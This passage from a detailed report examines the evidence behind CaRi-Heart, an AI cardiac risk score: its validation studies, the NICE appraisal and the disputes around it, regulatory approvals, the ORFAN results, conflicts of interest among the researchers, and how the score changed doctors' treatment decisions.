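The comparison behind these gains in AUC favours CaRi-Heart. The clinical model used only age, sex, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and smoking, with no information from the scan, whereas NHS doctors also have the CTCA report. Some of the gain must come from plaque, and CRISP-CT gives a rough idea of how much. When its researchers added the raw FAI to a model that already included plaque, the AUC rose by 0.075 in Cleveland and 0.049 in Erlangen. The models are not identical, but the figures suggest that inflammation accounted for most of CaRi-Heart's gain in Cleveland and perhaps a third of its 0.149 gain in Erlangen. Oikonomou and colleagues report that CaRi-Heart still added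 predictive value when the comparison model included the extent of CAD.

AI-Risk put 611 people (15.6%) in a higher risk category than the clinical model had, and 662 (16.9%) in a lower one, so almost a third of patients changed category. The researchers checked whether the new estimates were better by calculating the net reclassification improvement, which rises when a new score increases the estimates of people who die and reduces those of people who survive. It was 0.42 in one cohort and 0.55 in the other, out of a maximum of 2. The new estimates were therefore better on balance, although many still moved the wrong way.

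The researchers also used decision curve analysis to assess whether decisions based on AI-Risk would do more good than harm. This method counts the people a doctor would correctly treat and subtracts a penalty for each person treated unnecessarily. The penalty depends on the risk at which the doctor starts treatment. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 5% or more accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts for one nineteenth. AI-Risk scored higher than the clinical model at every threshold from 1% to 10%. This calculation shows only that AI-Risk would select people better, since nobody in the study received treatment on the basis of the score.

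The paper also reports that 99.3% of people with an AI-Risk below 10% would not have a fatal cardiac event within eight years. A high figure is expected because such deaths were rare. Only 2.4% of the Cleveland patients died of heart disease during the study, so a test that labelled everyone low-risk would have been correct for 97.6% of them over that period.

The model's risk percentages are less certain than its ranking of patients. In Cleveland, it moderately overestimated risk for the people it rated as high-risk. The main text reports no such calibration check for Erlangen, where one would have been more informative because cardiac deaths were rarer. They occurred in 1.4% of patients there over a median of six years, compared with 2.4% over four and a half years in Cleveland. The model's percentages could therefore be too high for Erlangen, or for the NHS. NICE's advisers later questioned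 whether the Erlangen data were independent of the model's development.

Another limit is that the last years of the estimate depend on relatively few people. The researchers chose a period of eight years to match the length of the study, but half of the Cleveland patients were followed for less than four and a half years, and none for more than eight years and nine months.

### Authorisations in the UK, Europe and the United States

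By August 2021, when the paper appeared, CaRi-Heart had a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union. By March 2026 it also had a UKCA mark, the British equivalent. It is a class IIa medical device, one of the middle risk classes, and the marks cover its use in analysing the scans of adults aged 30 to 80 whose doctors have referred them for CTCA. NICE points out that the age limits could exclude some younger and older patients. Caristo also sells the product in Switzerland and Australia.

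The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted CaRi-Heart a De Novo authorisation, which Caristo announced on 29 July 2026. De Novo is the route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. The authorisation covers measuring coronary inflammation from routine CTCA scans and estimating the risk of cardiovascular death. The FDA had already cleared a separate Caristo product, CaRi-Plaque, in 2025. According to MedTech Dive, CaRi-Plaque measures plaque and narrowing.

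### Eight years or ten?

The product that NICE described in its March 2026 scope estimates the risk of cardiac death over eight years. On the day NICE published its recommendation, however, the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre announced that CaRi-Heart could predict heart attacks "a decade in advance", and the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) used almost the same phrase.

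In its announcement of the US authorisation, Caristo Diagnostics (2026) describes the risk score as an estimate of cardiovascular mortality over ten years. It is unclear whether UK hospitals have received this ten-year version since March. The 2021 study cannot have been the basis for a ten-year figure, because it followed no patient for longer than 109 months, or just over nine years. Caristo Diagnostics (2025) reported more recent data, in which the FAI-Score predicted cardiac death over ten years better than a blood test for inflammation did.

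Caristo was using the headline phrase before the US authorisation, in a press release about American billing codes from the first half of 2025. The release, *AMA Approves CPT Codes for Caristo's AI-Powered Heart Disease Risk Stratification*, says a 2024 study in *The Lancet* showed that the technology predicts heart attacks "up to a decade before they strike". That study tested AI-Risk against a combined count of major cardiac events as well as cardiac deaths, so the mention of heart attacks has some basis. But the percentage in a patient's report is a risk of death, in both the eight-year and the ten-year version.

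The difference in period can also change a patient's risk class. If yearly risk stayed constant, a 5% risk over eight years would become 6.2% over ten, and 10% would become 12.3%. In practice the gap would be larger, because risk rises with age and because cardiovascular deaths normally include fatal strokes, while cardiac deaths do not. A doctor who applied the UK thresholds to the American percentage would therefore put some patients in a higher class though their risk was the same.

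## Why NICE said no in March 2023

On 9 March 2023 NICE recommended that hospitals use CaRi-Heart only in research until researchers had collected more evidence and identified treatments that reduce coronary inflammation and cardiac death. NICE published the guidance as HTE4 and renumbered it HTG663 in December 2025 without changing the recommendations.

The committee reached its decision on 16 December 2022, when early value assessment was still a pilot scheme. According to NICE's *Diagnostics Advisory Committee (DAC) meeting minutes*, 11 standing members met by Zoom with seven heart and imaging specialists and a lay member, and agreed on the draft guidance by consensus in the private part of the meeting. NICE let one cardiologist take part who had used CaRi-Heart for a few private patients, and another who worked for Oxford University Hospitals, which had received NHS money to try out the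 software.

The committee had to consider four steps, from a better prediction to a worthwhile purchase. It found good support only for the first.

| Step | Evidence available | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| CaRi-Heart predicts cardiac death better | One study of 3,912 people | Likely, but the gain over UK practice was uncertain |
| Doctors change treatment because of the result | None published; an NHS study was under way | Uncertain |
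| Patients have fewer heart attacks or live longer | None | Unclear without a treatment strategy |
| The benefit justifies the cost | None, and no NHS price | Unknown, but the total cost could be substantial |

### One study among 3,230 references

The external assessment group (EAG) came from Kleijnen Systematic Reviews, a company in York, and worked with health economists in Rotterdam and Oxford. *A cloud-based medical device for predicting cardiac risk* (Westwood, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes its review. The group searched 24 databases for evidence on how well CaRi-Heart predicts risk, how many patients fall into each risk class, how the result affects treatment and health, and what the test costs. It found 3,230 separate references, read 50 in full and kept one study, the 2021 paper by Oikonomou and colleagues. It found no evidence on the test's cost or its effects on treatment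 and health.

This was a rapid review, so one person screened most of the titles alone. The review probably missed little, because the searches had already found every relevant publication that Caristo sent.

Westwood and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias, partly because so few people had died. The risk model seemed to use eight predictors. Cleveland had 48 cardiac deaths, or six per predictor, and Erlangen had 26, or about three per predictor. A few more or fewer deaths could have changed the model noticeably.

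The researchers had also left out 327 of 4,239 eligible patients, mostly because of poor images. Caristo put the software's failure rate at under 3%, but Westwood and colleagues thought it could be as high as 10% in practice if the software could not analyse such images.

The movement between risk classes also looks smaller in the EAG's figures. Oikonomou and colleagues had reported that almost a third of patients changed category. When Westwood and colleagues put everyone with a risk under 5% into a single class, only 679 people (17%) changed. The other patients who had changed category had moved between a risk below 1% and one of 1% to 5%, and the developers' own flowchart recommends the same lifestyle advice for both. Only 53 people (1.4%) went from under 5% to over 10%.

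### A comparison that UK doctors would not make

The clinical experts on the committee said that the 2021 study had compared CaRi-Heart with a method UK doctors do not use, because the study's clinical model left out the scan results. Some patients may therefore have moved into a higher risk class only because the software counted plaque that their doctor could already see on the scan.

Caristo replied that guidelines require doctors to record only whether there is a significant narrowing, and that AI-Risk already included the degree of narrowing. The study itself provides a better answer, because when the researchers added the extent of CAD to the clinical model, its AUC was 0.733, compared with 0.863 for AI-Risk. This suggests that plaque does not explain the whole gain. But the comparison favours AI-Risk because it pooled the Erlangen patients with the Cleveland patients whose data the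 researchers had used to build AI-Risk. It also left out calcium and high-risk plaque features.

A fairer comparison was hard to define because the experts were unsure what counted as standard UK care. NICE did not recommend a formal risk score for these patients, and practice varied. The committee decided that future studies should compare CaRi-Heart with an assessment of the CTCA images and clinical risk factors, and with QRISK3 for people with no CAD on the scan. Caristo said health economists at Oxford were preparing two comparisons, one with what NHS doctors did in practice and one with NICE's guidelines followed exactly.

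### The dispute over the German patients

Oikonomou and colleagues built AI-Risk from the Cleveland patients and tested it on those from Erlangen. In CRISP-CT, the researchers had done the reverse, choosing their cut-off for the FAI in Erlangen and then testing it in Cleveland.

The EAG and Caristo argued about this in the comments on NICE's *Diagnostics Assessment Report (DAR)*. The EAG said that CRISP-CT had already used the Erlangen patients to develop a model that combined the FAI with most of the factors later used in AI-Risk, so the researchers knew how the index related to deaths in Erlangen before they built the product. They had also used both groups to work out the correction for tube voltage. The EAG therefore thought that nobody had yet tested AI-Risk on a truly independent population.

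Caristo called this factually incorrect. It said the 2018 study had examined the two groups in parallel and had not trained a prediction model on either. The Erlangen data had supplied only the cut-off, which the researchers needed for their graphs and which CaRi-Heart does not use. It added that European regulators had accepted Erlangen as an independent test, and that statisticians at *The Lancet* had reviewed the 2018 study.

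The EAG maintained its position. It considered the cut-off irrelevant and answered that "no peer review process is infallible". It also noticed that Caristo, while denying that the 2018 study had developed a model, had referred the reviewers to that study's supplement for details of how the models were set up. On a smaller point, the EAG accepted that it had marked the study down for using the cut-off in AI-Risk because of a misunderstanding.

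Caristo and the EAG were partly arguing about different things. Caristo's denial is consistent with how the researchers calculated the weights in the risk model, which was from the Cleveland patients alone. But the EAG was also concerned with earlier choices, such as which factors to include and how to correct the scans, and the researchers had already seen the Erlangen results when they built AI-Risk. Erlangen was therefore a better test than Cleveland, but a weaker one than a hospital whose data they had never examined. The committee was uncertain whether the Erlangen test was truly independent, because the two papers did not report enough detail.

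Data from new patients could settle the question, and Caristo said that the University of Oxford was running a UK study called ORFAN (Oxford Risk Factors and Non-invasive Imaging). The EAG had described ORFAN as a study of 15,000 people that would finish in 2030. Caristo objected that this was only one part of the study, and that another part already had outcomes for 65,000 UK patients. The EAG promised to correct its report, but the version published in July 2024 still has the old figures.

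### No agreed treatment for a high score

A patient expert told the committee that a high-risk result could make someone anxious but could still help people who received clear information about treatment. It was not clear what that treatment would be. Caristo suggested starting statins in people with no CAD on the scan, stronger statin treatment for those with non-obstructive CAD, and adding drugs such as colchicine for those with obstructive CAD. The experts were comfortable with the statins. But colchicine was not licensed or recommended in the UK for this purpose, and Westwood and colleagues found no clear evidence that it reduced cardiac deaths, the outcome that AI-Risk predicts.

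The committee thought people with no CAD on the scan might gain most, because few would otherwise be offered a statin. But some of them already take one for other conditions, and it was unclear what more a doctor could offer those patients.

Caristo argued that NICE was asking too much of a risk test. No trial had shown that using QRISK3 improves patients' health, yet doctors use it widely because the treatments it leads to are known to work. The EAG replied that the NHS was not being asked to pay for QRISK3 as a new product. NICE made a more substantial objection in its replies to comments on its *Early Value Consultation Document*: CaRi-Heart picks out people partly by inflammation, while the trials behind existing guidelines chose their patients in other ways. Two people can have the same percentage risk, one because of narrowed arteries and the other because of inflamed ones, and the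 same drug may not help both equally.

The statin trials give Caristo some support here. Westwood and colleagues looked at two analyses of 27 trials, in which statins reduced major vascular events by roughly a fifth or more at every level of risk, for a given fall in cholesterol. They considered both analyses to be at high risk of bias, and none of the evidence they found had grouped patients by coronary inflammation. But if statins work about equally well for everyone, the test is harder to justify, because the NHS could offer statins to more people without paying to find out who has inflammation. A risk score would still identify those with the most to gain, because the same proportional reduction prevents more deaths in a group at higher risk of dying.

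Caristo and NICE also disagreed about the effect of NICE's January 2023 proposal to let doctors consider statins for people with a ten-year risk below 10%. Caristo said the proposal strengthened its case, because doctors would need a way to decide which of these people to treat. NICE replied that if more people were eligible for statins anyway, CaRi-Heart might change treatment for fewer people. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the newly eligible people doctors would treat without the test, and nobody had measured that.

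### £495 a scan and a model without numbers

Caristo charged £495 per scan in private practice, including the analysis, the report and training for doctors. It had not set an NHS price but said it intended to offer a discount. At the private price, analysing the roughly 300,000 scans done in England each year would cost about £149 million. Extra GP appointments, extra cardiologist time and any expensive new drugs would add to that.

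This was a strong argument against a conditional recommendation, because so many people have the scan that the NHS might have spent a large sum before it knew whether the test worked.

The EAG designed a model to calculate whether CaRi-Heart was worth its price, but lacked the data to run it. The first part of the model divides patients by their scan result into no CAD, non-obstructive CAD and obstructive CAD. With CaRi-Heart, each group splits into three classes of AI-Risk, which makes nine groups, each with its own treatment. A further group covers scans that the software cannot analyse. The second part follows patients for the rest of their lives, perhaps in steps of a year, and counts their heart attacks and other events, deaths, costs and QALYs. No study had reported how many people fell into each of the nine groups, or how treating them differently would affect their health.

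Health economists at Oxford, led by Apostolos Tsiachristas, were already building a simpler model. It covered eight years instead of a lifetime and grouped patients by AI-Risk but not by what the scan showed. The committee's clinical experts preferred the EAG's design on both points. Tsiachristas also co-wrote the EAG's report, which lists no conflicts of interest. EAGs are supposed to be independent, and CaRi-Heart originated at his university, although the report is hardly favourable to the product.

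### What changed between the draft and the final text

NICE received 15 comments on the draft, 14 of them from Caristo. The other came from the British Cardiovascular Society, which said it understood the recommendation and looked forward to more research.

NICE kept the same decision, but its new wording made the reasons clearer. In its draft, NICE wrote that CaRi-Heart was "not recommended for use while further evidence is generated". Caristo pointed out that private clinics in the UK, Europe and Australia were using the test, so NICE limited the sentence to the NHS. NICE also added that research should continue while treatment strategies were identified. The draft's reasons had begun with the unmet need to identify people at risk more accurately. NICE replaced that sentence with a statement that, without a clear treatment strategy, it is uncertain whether the test would improve patients'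 health.

Caristo made more progress on the kind of evidence it would need. It argued that a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths would take five to ten years. The committee had already accepted that such a trial would be difficult and that treatments might change before it ended. In the final text, NICE stated more plainly that it would accept linked evidence, which combines separate studies of prediction, treatment changes and treatment effects. But it still described a study of patients' outcomes as ideal, and said the existing studies were not enough for the linked approach because none showed that treating coronary inflammation prevents heart attacks or deaths.

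Caristo expected some of the missing data soon after the guidance. The first results from its study in four NHS trusts were due by the end of March 2023, and the first ORFAN results by the end of June.

### The four research questions

NICE asked researchers to find out:

1. **Outcomes:** how the health of people with suspected CAD might change after CaRi-Heart testing and appropriate treatment.
2. **Clinical decisions:** how the results affect what doctors do, compared with standard UK practice.
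3. **Costs:** what the NHS would spend on the test, on training and on care later in the pathway.
4. **Validation:** how well CaRi-Heart predicts risk in a UK population, particularly in women, people from different ethnic backgrounds and people with no CAD on the scan.

NICE singled out women because doctors often underdiagnose them, which can limit their access to treatment. The 2021 study had reported similar results for both sexes. However, its data on ethnicity came only from Cleveland, and the estimate for people who were neither white nor black was very imprecise. The study also gave no separate result for people with no CAD. The nearest group included anyone with a narrowing of up to 50%, so the study could not show how well the score worked in the patients the committee thought might benefit most.

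## How well the score predicts cardiac deaths: the cohort studies of 2024 and 2026

The first ORFAN results appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2024. Caristo had told NICE to expect them by the end of June 2023. *Inflammatory risk and cardiovascular events in patients without obstructive coronary artery disease* (Chan, Wahome and colleagues, 2024) reports on two groups of NHS patients. The researchers used the larger group, of 40,091 people, to study who has a heart attack or dies after a heart scan. The evidence on CaRi-Heart comes from the smaller group, of 3,393 people, whose scans they analysed with the software.

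### Most deaths were among people without obstructive CAD

The 40,091 people had a CTCA as part of ordinary care at eight English hospitals between 2010 and 2021. Chan and colleagues linked their scan reports to national records of hospital admissions and deaths. They counted heart attacks, new heart failure and cardiac deaths as MACE. The median follow-up was 2.7 years.

| | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
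|---|---|---|
| People | 32,533 (81.1%) | 7,558 (18.9%) |
| MACE | 2,857 (66.3%) | 1,450 (33.7%) |
| Cardiac deaths | 1,118 (63.7%) | 636 (36.3%) |
| Share of the group who died of heart disease | 3.4% | 8.4% |

Of every 1,000 people scanned, 811 did not have obstructive CAD, and 28 of them (3.4%) died of heart disease. Of the 189 who had it, 16 (8.4%) died of heart disease. People with obstructive CAD were therefore about two and a half times as likely to die of heart disease, but 28 of the 44 deaths were in the larger group without it, whom a clinic would normally reassure and send home.

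Much of the difference in risk between the groups came from age, other illnesses and treatment. After adjustment for these, the hazard ratio for cardiac death with obstructive CAD was only 1.42 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.59). Stents, surgery and stronger drugs after the scan probably also kept some people with obstructive CAD alive.

These figures are a good reason to pay more attention to people without obstructive CAD, but they do not show that a test can identify which 28 of the 811 will die. Offering all 811 a statin would reach all 28 without a test. A score is useful if it finds most of the 28 within a much smaller group.

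### The risk with one, two or three inflamed arteries

The 3,393 people in the smaller group had their scans between 2010 and 2015 at the Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals, which specialise in heart and lung disease. Their median follow-up was 7.7 years, and 339 died of heart disease. The 2021 study had only 74 cardiac deaths across its two cohorts, and this small number was one of the EAG's main criticisms.

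ORFAN also largely resolves the EAG's doubts about the Erlangen data. Regulations did not allow the researchers to retrain CaRi-Heart, so they used a fixed version with a risk model built on American patients. They also locked the database of scores before adding the death records.

The FAI-Score strongly predicted cardiac death. The table divides people into quarters by their score for the left anterior descending artery. The numbers of deaths are calculated from the counts printed under the paper's survival curves. The hazard ratios are not adjusted for other risk factors.

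| FAI-Score, left anterior descending artery | People | Cardiac deaths within ten years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 863 | 11 | 1 (reference) |
| Second quarter | 808 | 44 | 3.87 |
| Third quarter | 842 | 90 | 8.30 |
| Highest quarter | 818 | 175 | 20.20 |

The hazard ratio for the highest quarter compared with the lowest was 10.49 in people without obstructive CAD and 5.15 in people with it.

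Chan and colleagues also counted how many of each person's three main arteries had a score in the top quarter. They compared these people with those whose scores were in the bottom quarter for all three arteries. The hazard ratio for cardiac death was 13.0 for people with one artery in the top quarter, 20.4 for those with two and 29.8 for those with three. The hazard ratio for MACE was 12.6 for people with three.

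The paper's most striking figure, 29.8, compares two extremes. The survival curves include 494 people with three inflamed arteries and 558 in the reference group, and the comparison leaves out about half the cohort. By the same calculation, about 122 of the 494 died of heart disease, compared with 6 of the 558. Because there were so few deaths in the reference group, the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 13.9 to 63.9.

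The two groups also seem to have differed in much more than inflammation. Within four years, 94 of the 494 people with three inflamed arteries had left the analysis without a cardiac death, compared with 8 of the 558 in the other group. The researchers had records for at least five years after every scan, so most of those who left early had probably died of something else. A group with so many other deaths is likely to be older or in worse general health. Age is a plausible explanation because the FAI-Score rises with age.

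The adjusted results are therefore a better guide to what inflammation adds. They account for the usual risk factors, drugs, earlier stents or surgery, and the degree of narrowing. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for cardiac death for each standard deviation of the FAI-Score fell from 1.67 to 1.30 for the left anterior descending artery, from 1.95 to 1.43 for the left circumflex, and from 1.55 to 1.25 for the right coronary artery. All three remained statistically significant. But Chan and colleagues did not adjust for age or sex, because they treated the score as already corrected for both, so some of the remaining effect may still be due to age.

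NICE had asked how well the test works in people with no CAD on the scan. The closest group in ORFAN is 1,678 people with no plaque or minimal narrowing. Among them, each standard deviation increase in the FAI-Score was associated with a 31% to 45% higher adjusted risk of cardiac death, depending on the artery. Those in the very high AI-Risk class were 5.1 times as likely to die of heart disease as those in the low or medium class. In the 1,300 people who had a calcium scan, the FAI-Score remained predictive after adjustment for calcium.

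### Why a twentyfold difference improves the ranking only slightly

Even with a hazard ratio of 20, it is hard to tell from the FAI-Score who will die of heart disease. Suppose a doctor has to guess which of two people in the cohort died of heart disease, knowing that one did and only which quarter each person's score is in. The doctor picks the person in the higher quarter, or tosses a coin if both are in the same one. Based on the counts by quarter, the doctor would be right about 74% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.74.

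The hazard ratio of 20 compares only the highest and lowest quarters, while the AUC is calculated from everyone. In the highest quarter, 643 of the 818 people had no recorded cardiac death. Of the 320 people who died of heart disease, 145 were in the other three quarters.

Adding a second score helps even less if it mostly picks out the same people as the first. Chan and colleagues started with QRISK3, then added CAD-RADS, the standard grading of narrowing in a CTCA report, and finally AI-Risk. The AUCs for cardiac death over ten years were:

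| | Everyone | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 0.831 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| QRISK3 and CAD-RADS | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.732 |
| QRISK3, CAD-RADS and AI-Risk | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.773 |

AI-Risk raised the AUC for MACE from 0.789 to 0.805 in the whole group, which means it put 16 more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order. Among people without obstructive CAD, it put 28 more in the right order. Chance is very unlikely to explain these gains, but they are small.

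This comparison is much fairer than the one in 2021, which left the scan out of the clinical model, and it is close to what NICE's committee had asked for. The gain is much smaller, and some of it could come from plaque details that a careful doctor would already take into account, because CAD-RADS in this analysis measured only narrowing.

Other measures also favoured AI-Risk. Compared with QRISK3 alone, its classes produced a net reclassification improvement of 0.38 for cardiac death, out of a maximum of 2. This version of the measure counts every change in estimated risk, however small. The gap in average predicted risk between people who died of heart disease and those who did not was also 2.8 percentage points wider.

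QRISK3 did better than the researchers had expected for a calculator designed for people without symptoms. They point out that its designers used NHS records from the same period, whereas AI-Risk was developed from American data. This gave QRISK3 an advantage, but it would have the same advantage in practice, since NHS doctors would also be using it on NHS patients.

Two details make the comparison less certain. When a patient's smoking status was missing, the researchers estimated it partly from diseases on record in 2022, including circulatory disease. Patients who developed heart disease after the scan were therefore more likely to be counted as smokers, which could make both scores look more accurate than they would have been at the time of the scan. QRISK3 could also have been at a disadvantage, because the paper's list of its inputs includes treatment for high blood pressure but not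 the blood pressure reading or neighbourhood deprivation, both of which the full calculator uses.

### Were the predicted percentages right?

A doctor who prescribes a statin at a risk of 5% needs the percentage itself to be accurate. Chan and colleagues report excellent agreement between predicted and observed deaths, both in the whole group and in people without obstructive CAD, but they say the risk classes appeared to overestimate risk in people with obstructive CAD. NICE repeated this last point in its 2025 review.

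They attribute this to treatment. A scan that shows a serious narrowing usually leads to more tests, stronger drugs and sometimes a stent or bypass. If treatment prevents some of the deaths, a prediction based on the original scan will be too high. In this group, survival differed between the low or medium class and the high class only after the third year.

The counts under the survival curves confirm the good result for people without obstructive CAD but do not fit the claim of overestimation. The table shows cardiac deaths within eight years, the period that AI-Risk covers. The true risks are somewhat higher than these percentages because some people left the study before eight years.

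| AI-Risk class | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium (under 5%) | 45 of 1,621 (2.8%) | 17 of 183 (9.3%) |
| High (5% to under 10%) | 31 of 495 (6.3%) | 28 of 167 (16.8%) |
| Very high (10% or more) | 60 of 524 (11.5%) | 122 of 389 (31.4%) |

Among patients without obstructive CAD, the death rate in every class was within the expected range. Among those with obstructive CAD, it was almost twice the upper limit for the low or medium class and well above the limit for the high class, so by this measure the classes underestimated these patients' risk.

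The researchers may have compared deaths in each class with a predicted curve rather than with the class's limits. ORFAN's classes also depended on the FAI-Score in each artery, not just the AI-Risk percentage. The main text does not explain the difference. Doctors already treat people with obstructive CAD intensively, so an error in either direction should matter less for them. But a "low" result could still falsely reassure a patient whose arteries are seriously narrowed.

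The table also shows that even an accurate score has limits. Among people without obstructive CAD, 45 of the 136 cardiac deaths, or one in three, were in the low or medium class. In the very high class, 464 of the 524 people had no recorded cardiac death within eight years. Deaths were still concentrated in that class, which contained 20% of the people and 44% of the deaths.

The Cleveland and Erlangen results had left it unclear whether AI-Risk's percentages would be too high for the NHS. They were not too high at these two hospitals, but almost 30% of the patients there died of any cause during the study. Chan and colleagues included people sent for a CTCA for any clinical reason except congenital heart disease or a heart transplant, and did not report in the main text how many had chest pain. NICE recommends the test for people with chest pain, who may be healthier on average, so the percentages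 could be less accurate for them.

### How far ahead does the score predict?

Caristo Diagnostics' *The Lancet Publishes Results from World's Largest Coronary CT Registry* (2024) said that the technology could predict cardiac events "at least 10 years in advance". The ORFAN data give limited support for predictions that far ahead. Only about 390 of the 3,379 people with an AI-Risk class were still under observation after ten years, because most had been scanned too recently.

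Of about 323 cardiac deaths within ten years of the scan, 136 (42%) happened in the first two years and only 20 after the eighth, partly because fewer people were left to observe. But the score's success in ORFAN still depends heavily on people who died within a few years, so it is much weaker evidence that the score can predict a heart attack a decade away.

Statins reduce risk gradually, so a high score may come too late to help a patient who would die within months.

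### Women, ethnic minorities and unusable scans

The smaller ORFAN group included 1,479 women, 279 Asian patients and 100 Black patients. The main text gives no separate results for any of these subgroups, although NICE had asked for such evidence. At the group's overall death rate, about 28 of the Asian patients and 10 of the Black patients would have died of heart disease, too few to reliably check the predicted percentages.

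Unlike QRISK3, AI-Risk does not take ethnicity or deprivation into account. If people of South Asian heritage have a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, AI-Risk will allow for this only to the extent that the extra risk shows up as plaque or inflammation on the scan. Caristo sent NICE an unpublished abstract on how the score performs in different demographic and socioeconomic groups, but the results are confidential.

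Unusable scans were less of a problem than the EAG had feared. In ORFAN, the researchers excluded 74 of 3,666 scans (2%) for poor image quality, in line with Caristo's own figure. But specialist heart hospitals may produce better images than the average hospital. The scans were also at least five years old when the study ended, and more hospitals now use the low X-ray voltages that shift the FAI most. The software corrects for voltage, but ORFAN cannot show how well the correction works on newer scanners.

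Missing records affected the larger group more. The researchers started with 44,800 scans and excluded 4,709 (10.5%) because the patients had opted out of sharing their NHS data or the hospital had no scan report available. If these patients differed from the rest, the shares of deaths in the larger group could be slightly wrong.

### The 2026 study of 19,110 patients

On 11 November 2026, three weeks before NICE's recommendation, *JAMA Cardiology* published a study of 19,110 patients with a median follow-up of 6.7 years. Faisal (2026) writes in *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* that the study validates the approach behind CaRi-Heart. Caristo Diagnostics makes a stronger claim in the title of its press release, *Caristo's CaRi-Heart FAI-Score Demonstrates Superior Prognostic Capability in Landmark Study* (2026).

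The study may not have tested the scan that NICE's recommendation covers. *AI-derived inflammation score improves cardiovascular risk prediction beyond CAC* (Murphy, 2026), published on the same day, describes a study by Antoniades and colleagues of an FAI-Score taken from CT scans without injected dye. Doctors use these scans to measure calcium in the coronary arteries. The date and subject suggest that this is the same study, although Murphy names the journal as *JAMA*.

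The reason for a version without dye is that a calcium score of zero can be misleading. Heart attacks often start in soft, inflamed plaque that contains no calcium, so a patient with a score of zero may miss out on a statin. According to Murphy, the new score predicted events about as well as the established measures from CTCA. That result would support the idea that fat around the arteries helps predict risk. It would not show whether AI-Risk's percentages are right for people with chest pain, because those percentages depend on more than the FAI-Score.

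Hospitals cannot yet buy the version without dye. Caristo's chief executive, Steve Deitsch, said it was still in development when the company announced earlier results at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026 (Hodson, 2026, *New Data Validates FAI-Score Biomarker, Highlights Potential Non-Contrast Cardiac CT Opportunity*).

The study's median follow-up of 6.7 years does not reach the eight years that AI-Risk covers, let alone a decade. The study's size and length of follow-up also do not show how much the score adds to what doctors already know. In ORFAN, hazard ratios of 20 and 30 went with a gain in AUC of only 0.016.

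Another analysis at the August congress used ORFAN data from people without the standard risk factors, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and smoking. Hall (2026), in *What CCTA-Based AI Detection of Coronary Inflammation May Reveal About Patients*, reported that those with high inflammation had more than 12 times the risk of cardiovascular death. QRISK3 is likely to rate people without these risk factors as low-risk, so the test could be especially informative for them. But because their risk is low, 12 times that risk may still be small.

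### Who ran the studies

Many of the ORFAN researchers have financial or professional ties to Caristo. The paper's declaration of interests lists the following:

| Tie to Caristo | Authors |
|---|---|
| Founder, shareholder and director | Charalambos Antoniades, Keith Channon, Stefan Neubauer |
| Employee | Muhammad Siddique, Yogesh Sohan, Pete Tomlins |
| Stock options | Evangelos Oikonomou |
| Inventor on patents licensed to Caristo | Charalambos Antoniades, Alexios Antonopoulos, Keith Channon, Stefan Neubauer |
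| Consulting fees or advisory board | Ron Blankstein, Keith Channon, Milind Desai, Edward Nicol |

Cheerag Shirodaria, the company's fourth founder, is also an author. The paper lists Caristo among Shirodaria's affiliations, but the declaration does not mention Shirodaria's interest in the company.

The three founders in the table conceived the study with John Deanfield of University College London. Antoniades also directed the project, wrote the report and was one of three authors who verified the data.

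Several features of the study reduce the risk of bias. The deaths came from national records, and the researchers fixed the scores before they saw the outcomes. Public bodies and the British Heart Foundation paid for the work but had no part in the analysis. Bias could still enter through choices such as which groups to compare and which results to emphasise. The abstract, for example, gives the hazard ratio of 29.8 but none of the AUCs.

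Hodson reports that Caristo called the research it announced in August 2026 "independent" and "University of Oxford-led". Oxford is formally separate from the company. ORFAN was an external validation because it tested the score on new patients, but the research team included the people who had developed the score.

Teams that included Caristo's founders and employees ran both published tests of the commercial score, in 2021 and 2024. Groups without such ties have mostly tested the fat's average attenuation instead, with mixed results. An outside team could test the score independently by sending Caristo scans without the patients' outcomes, then comparing the scores with the deaths. Reanalysing ORFAN would be harder, because Chan and colleagues offer to share only aggregated data, and requests go to Antoniades.

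## What doctors changed after seeing the report, and whether patients benefit

When NICE restricted CaRi-Heart to research in 2023, it had no published evidence that doctors changed treatment because of the report or that patients benefited. Results from Caristo's study of what doctors in four NHS trusts did with the report came out in May 2024, with those from the ORFAN cohorts.

### Four trusts and 744 patients

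*Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* (Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 744 consecutive patients who had a CTCA for suspected CAD at hospitals in Oxford, Milton Keynes, Leicester and Wolverhampton in 2021 and 2022. Clinicians at each hospital read the CTCA for narrowing and visible plaque, calculated a QRISK3 score and wrote down a treatment plan. They then received the CaRi-Heart report and recorded how it changed the plan.

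It changed the plan for 45% of patients, or about 335 people:

| Change to the plan | Share of patients | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Start a statin | 24% | 179 |
| Increase the dose of a statin | 13% | 97 |
| Add a treatment other than a statin | 8% | 60 |

The patients in the last row were already on the highest dose of a statin, and NICE says it does not recommend the changes their doctors made. The most common addition was colchicine, which doctors chose for 8.3% of all the patients. They chose aspirin for 2.4% and icosapent ethyl, a purified fish oil, for 0.4%.

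The three shares add up to 45%, so every change was towards more treatment. In the 2021 study, AI-Risk moved slightly more people into a lower risk category than into a higher one. If that also happened here, the lower estimates did not lead doctors to reduce treatment.

The same clinicians made two plans for each patient, so differences between patients cannot explain the result, and it is good evidence that the report influences doctors. But no group of doctors reviewed their plans a second time without CaRi-Heart, and some would probably have changed their minds anyway, especially when asked in a survey what had changed. The study also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the inflammation score and how much came from a document drawing attention to plaque and risk factors the doctor already knew about. A trial could test this by giving half the doctors a report without the inflammation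 results.

Some of Tsiachristas's co-authors founded or work for Caristo, the test's developer, and one of the study's four sites was Oxford, where the technology originated.

### In Jersey, most high-risk results came from the inflammation percentile

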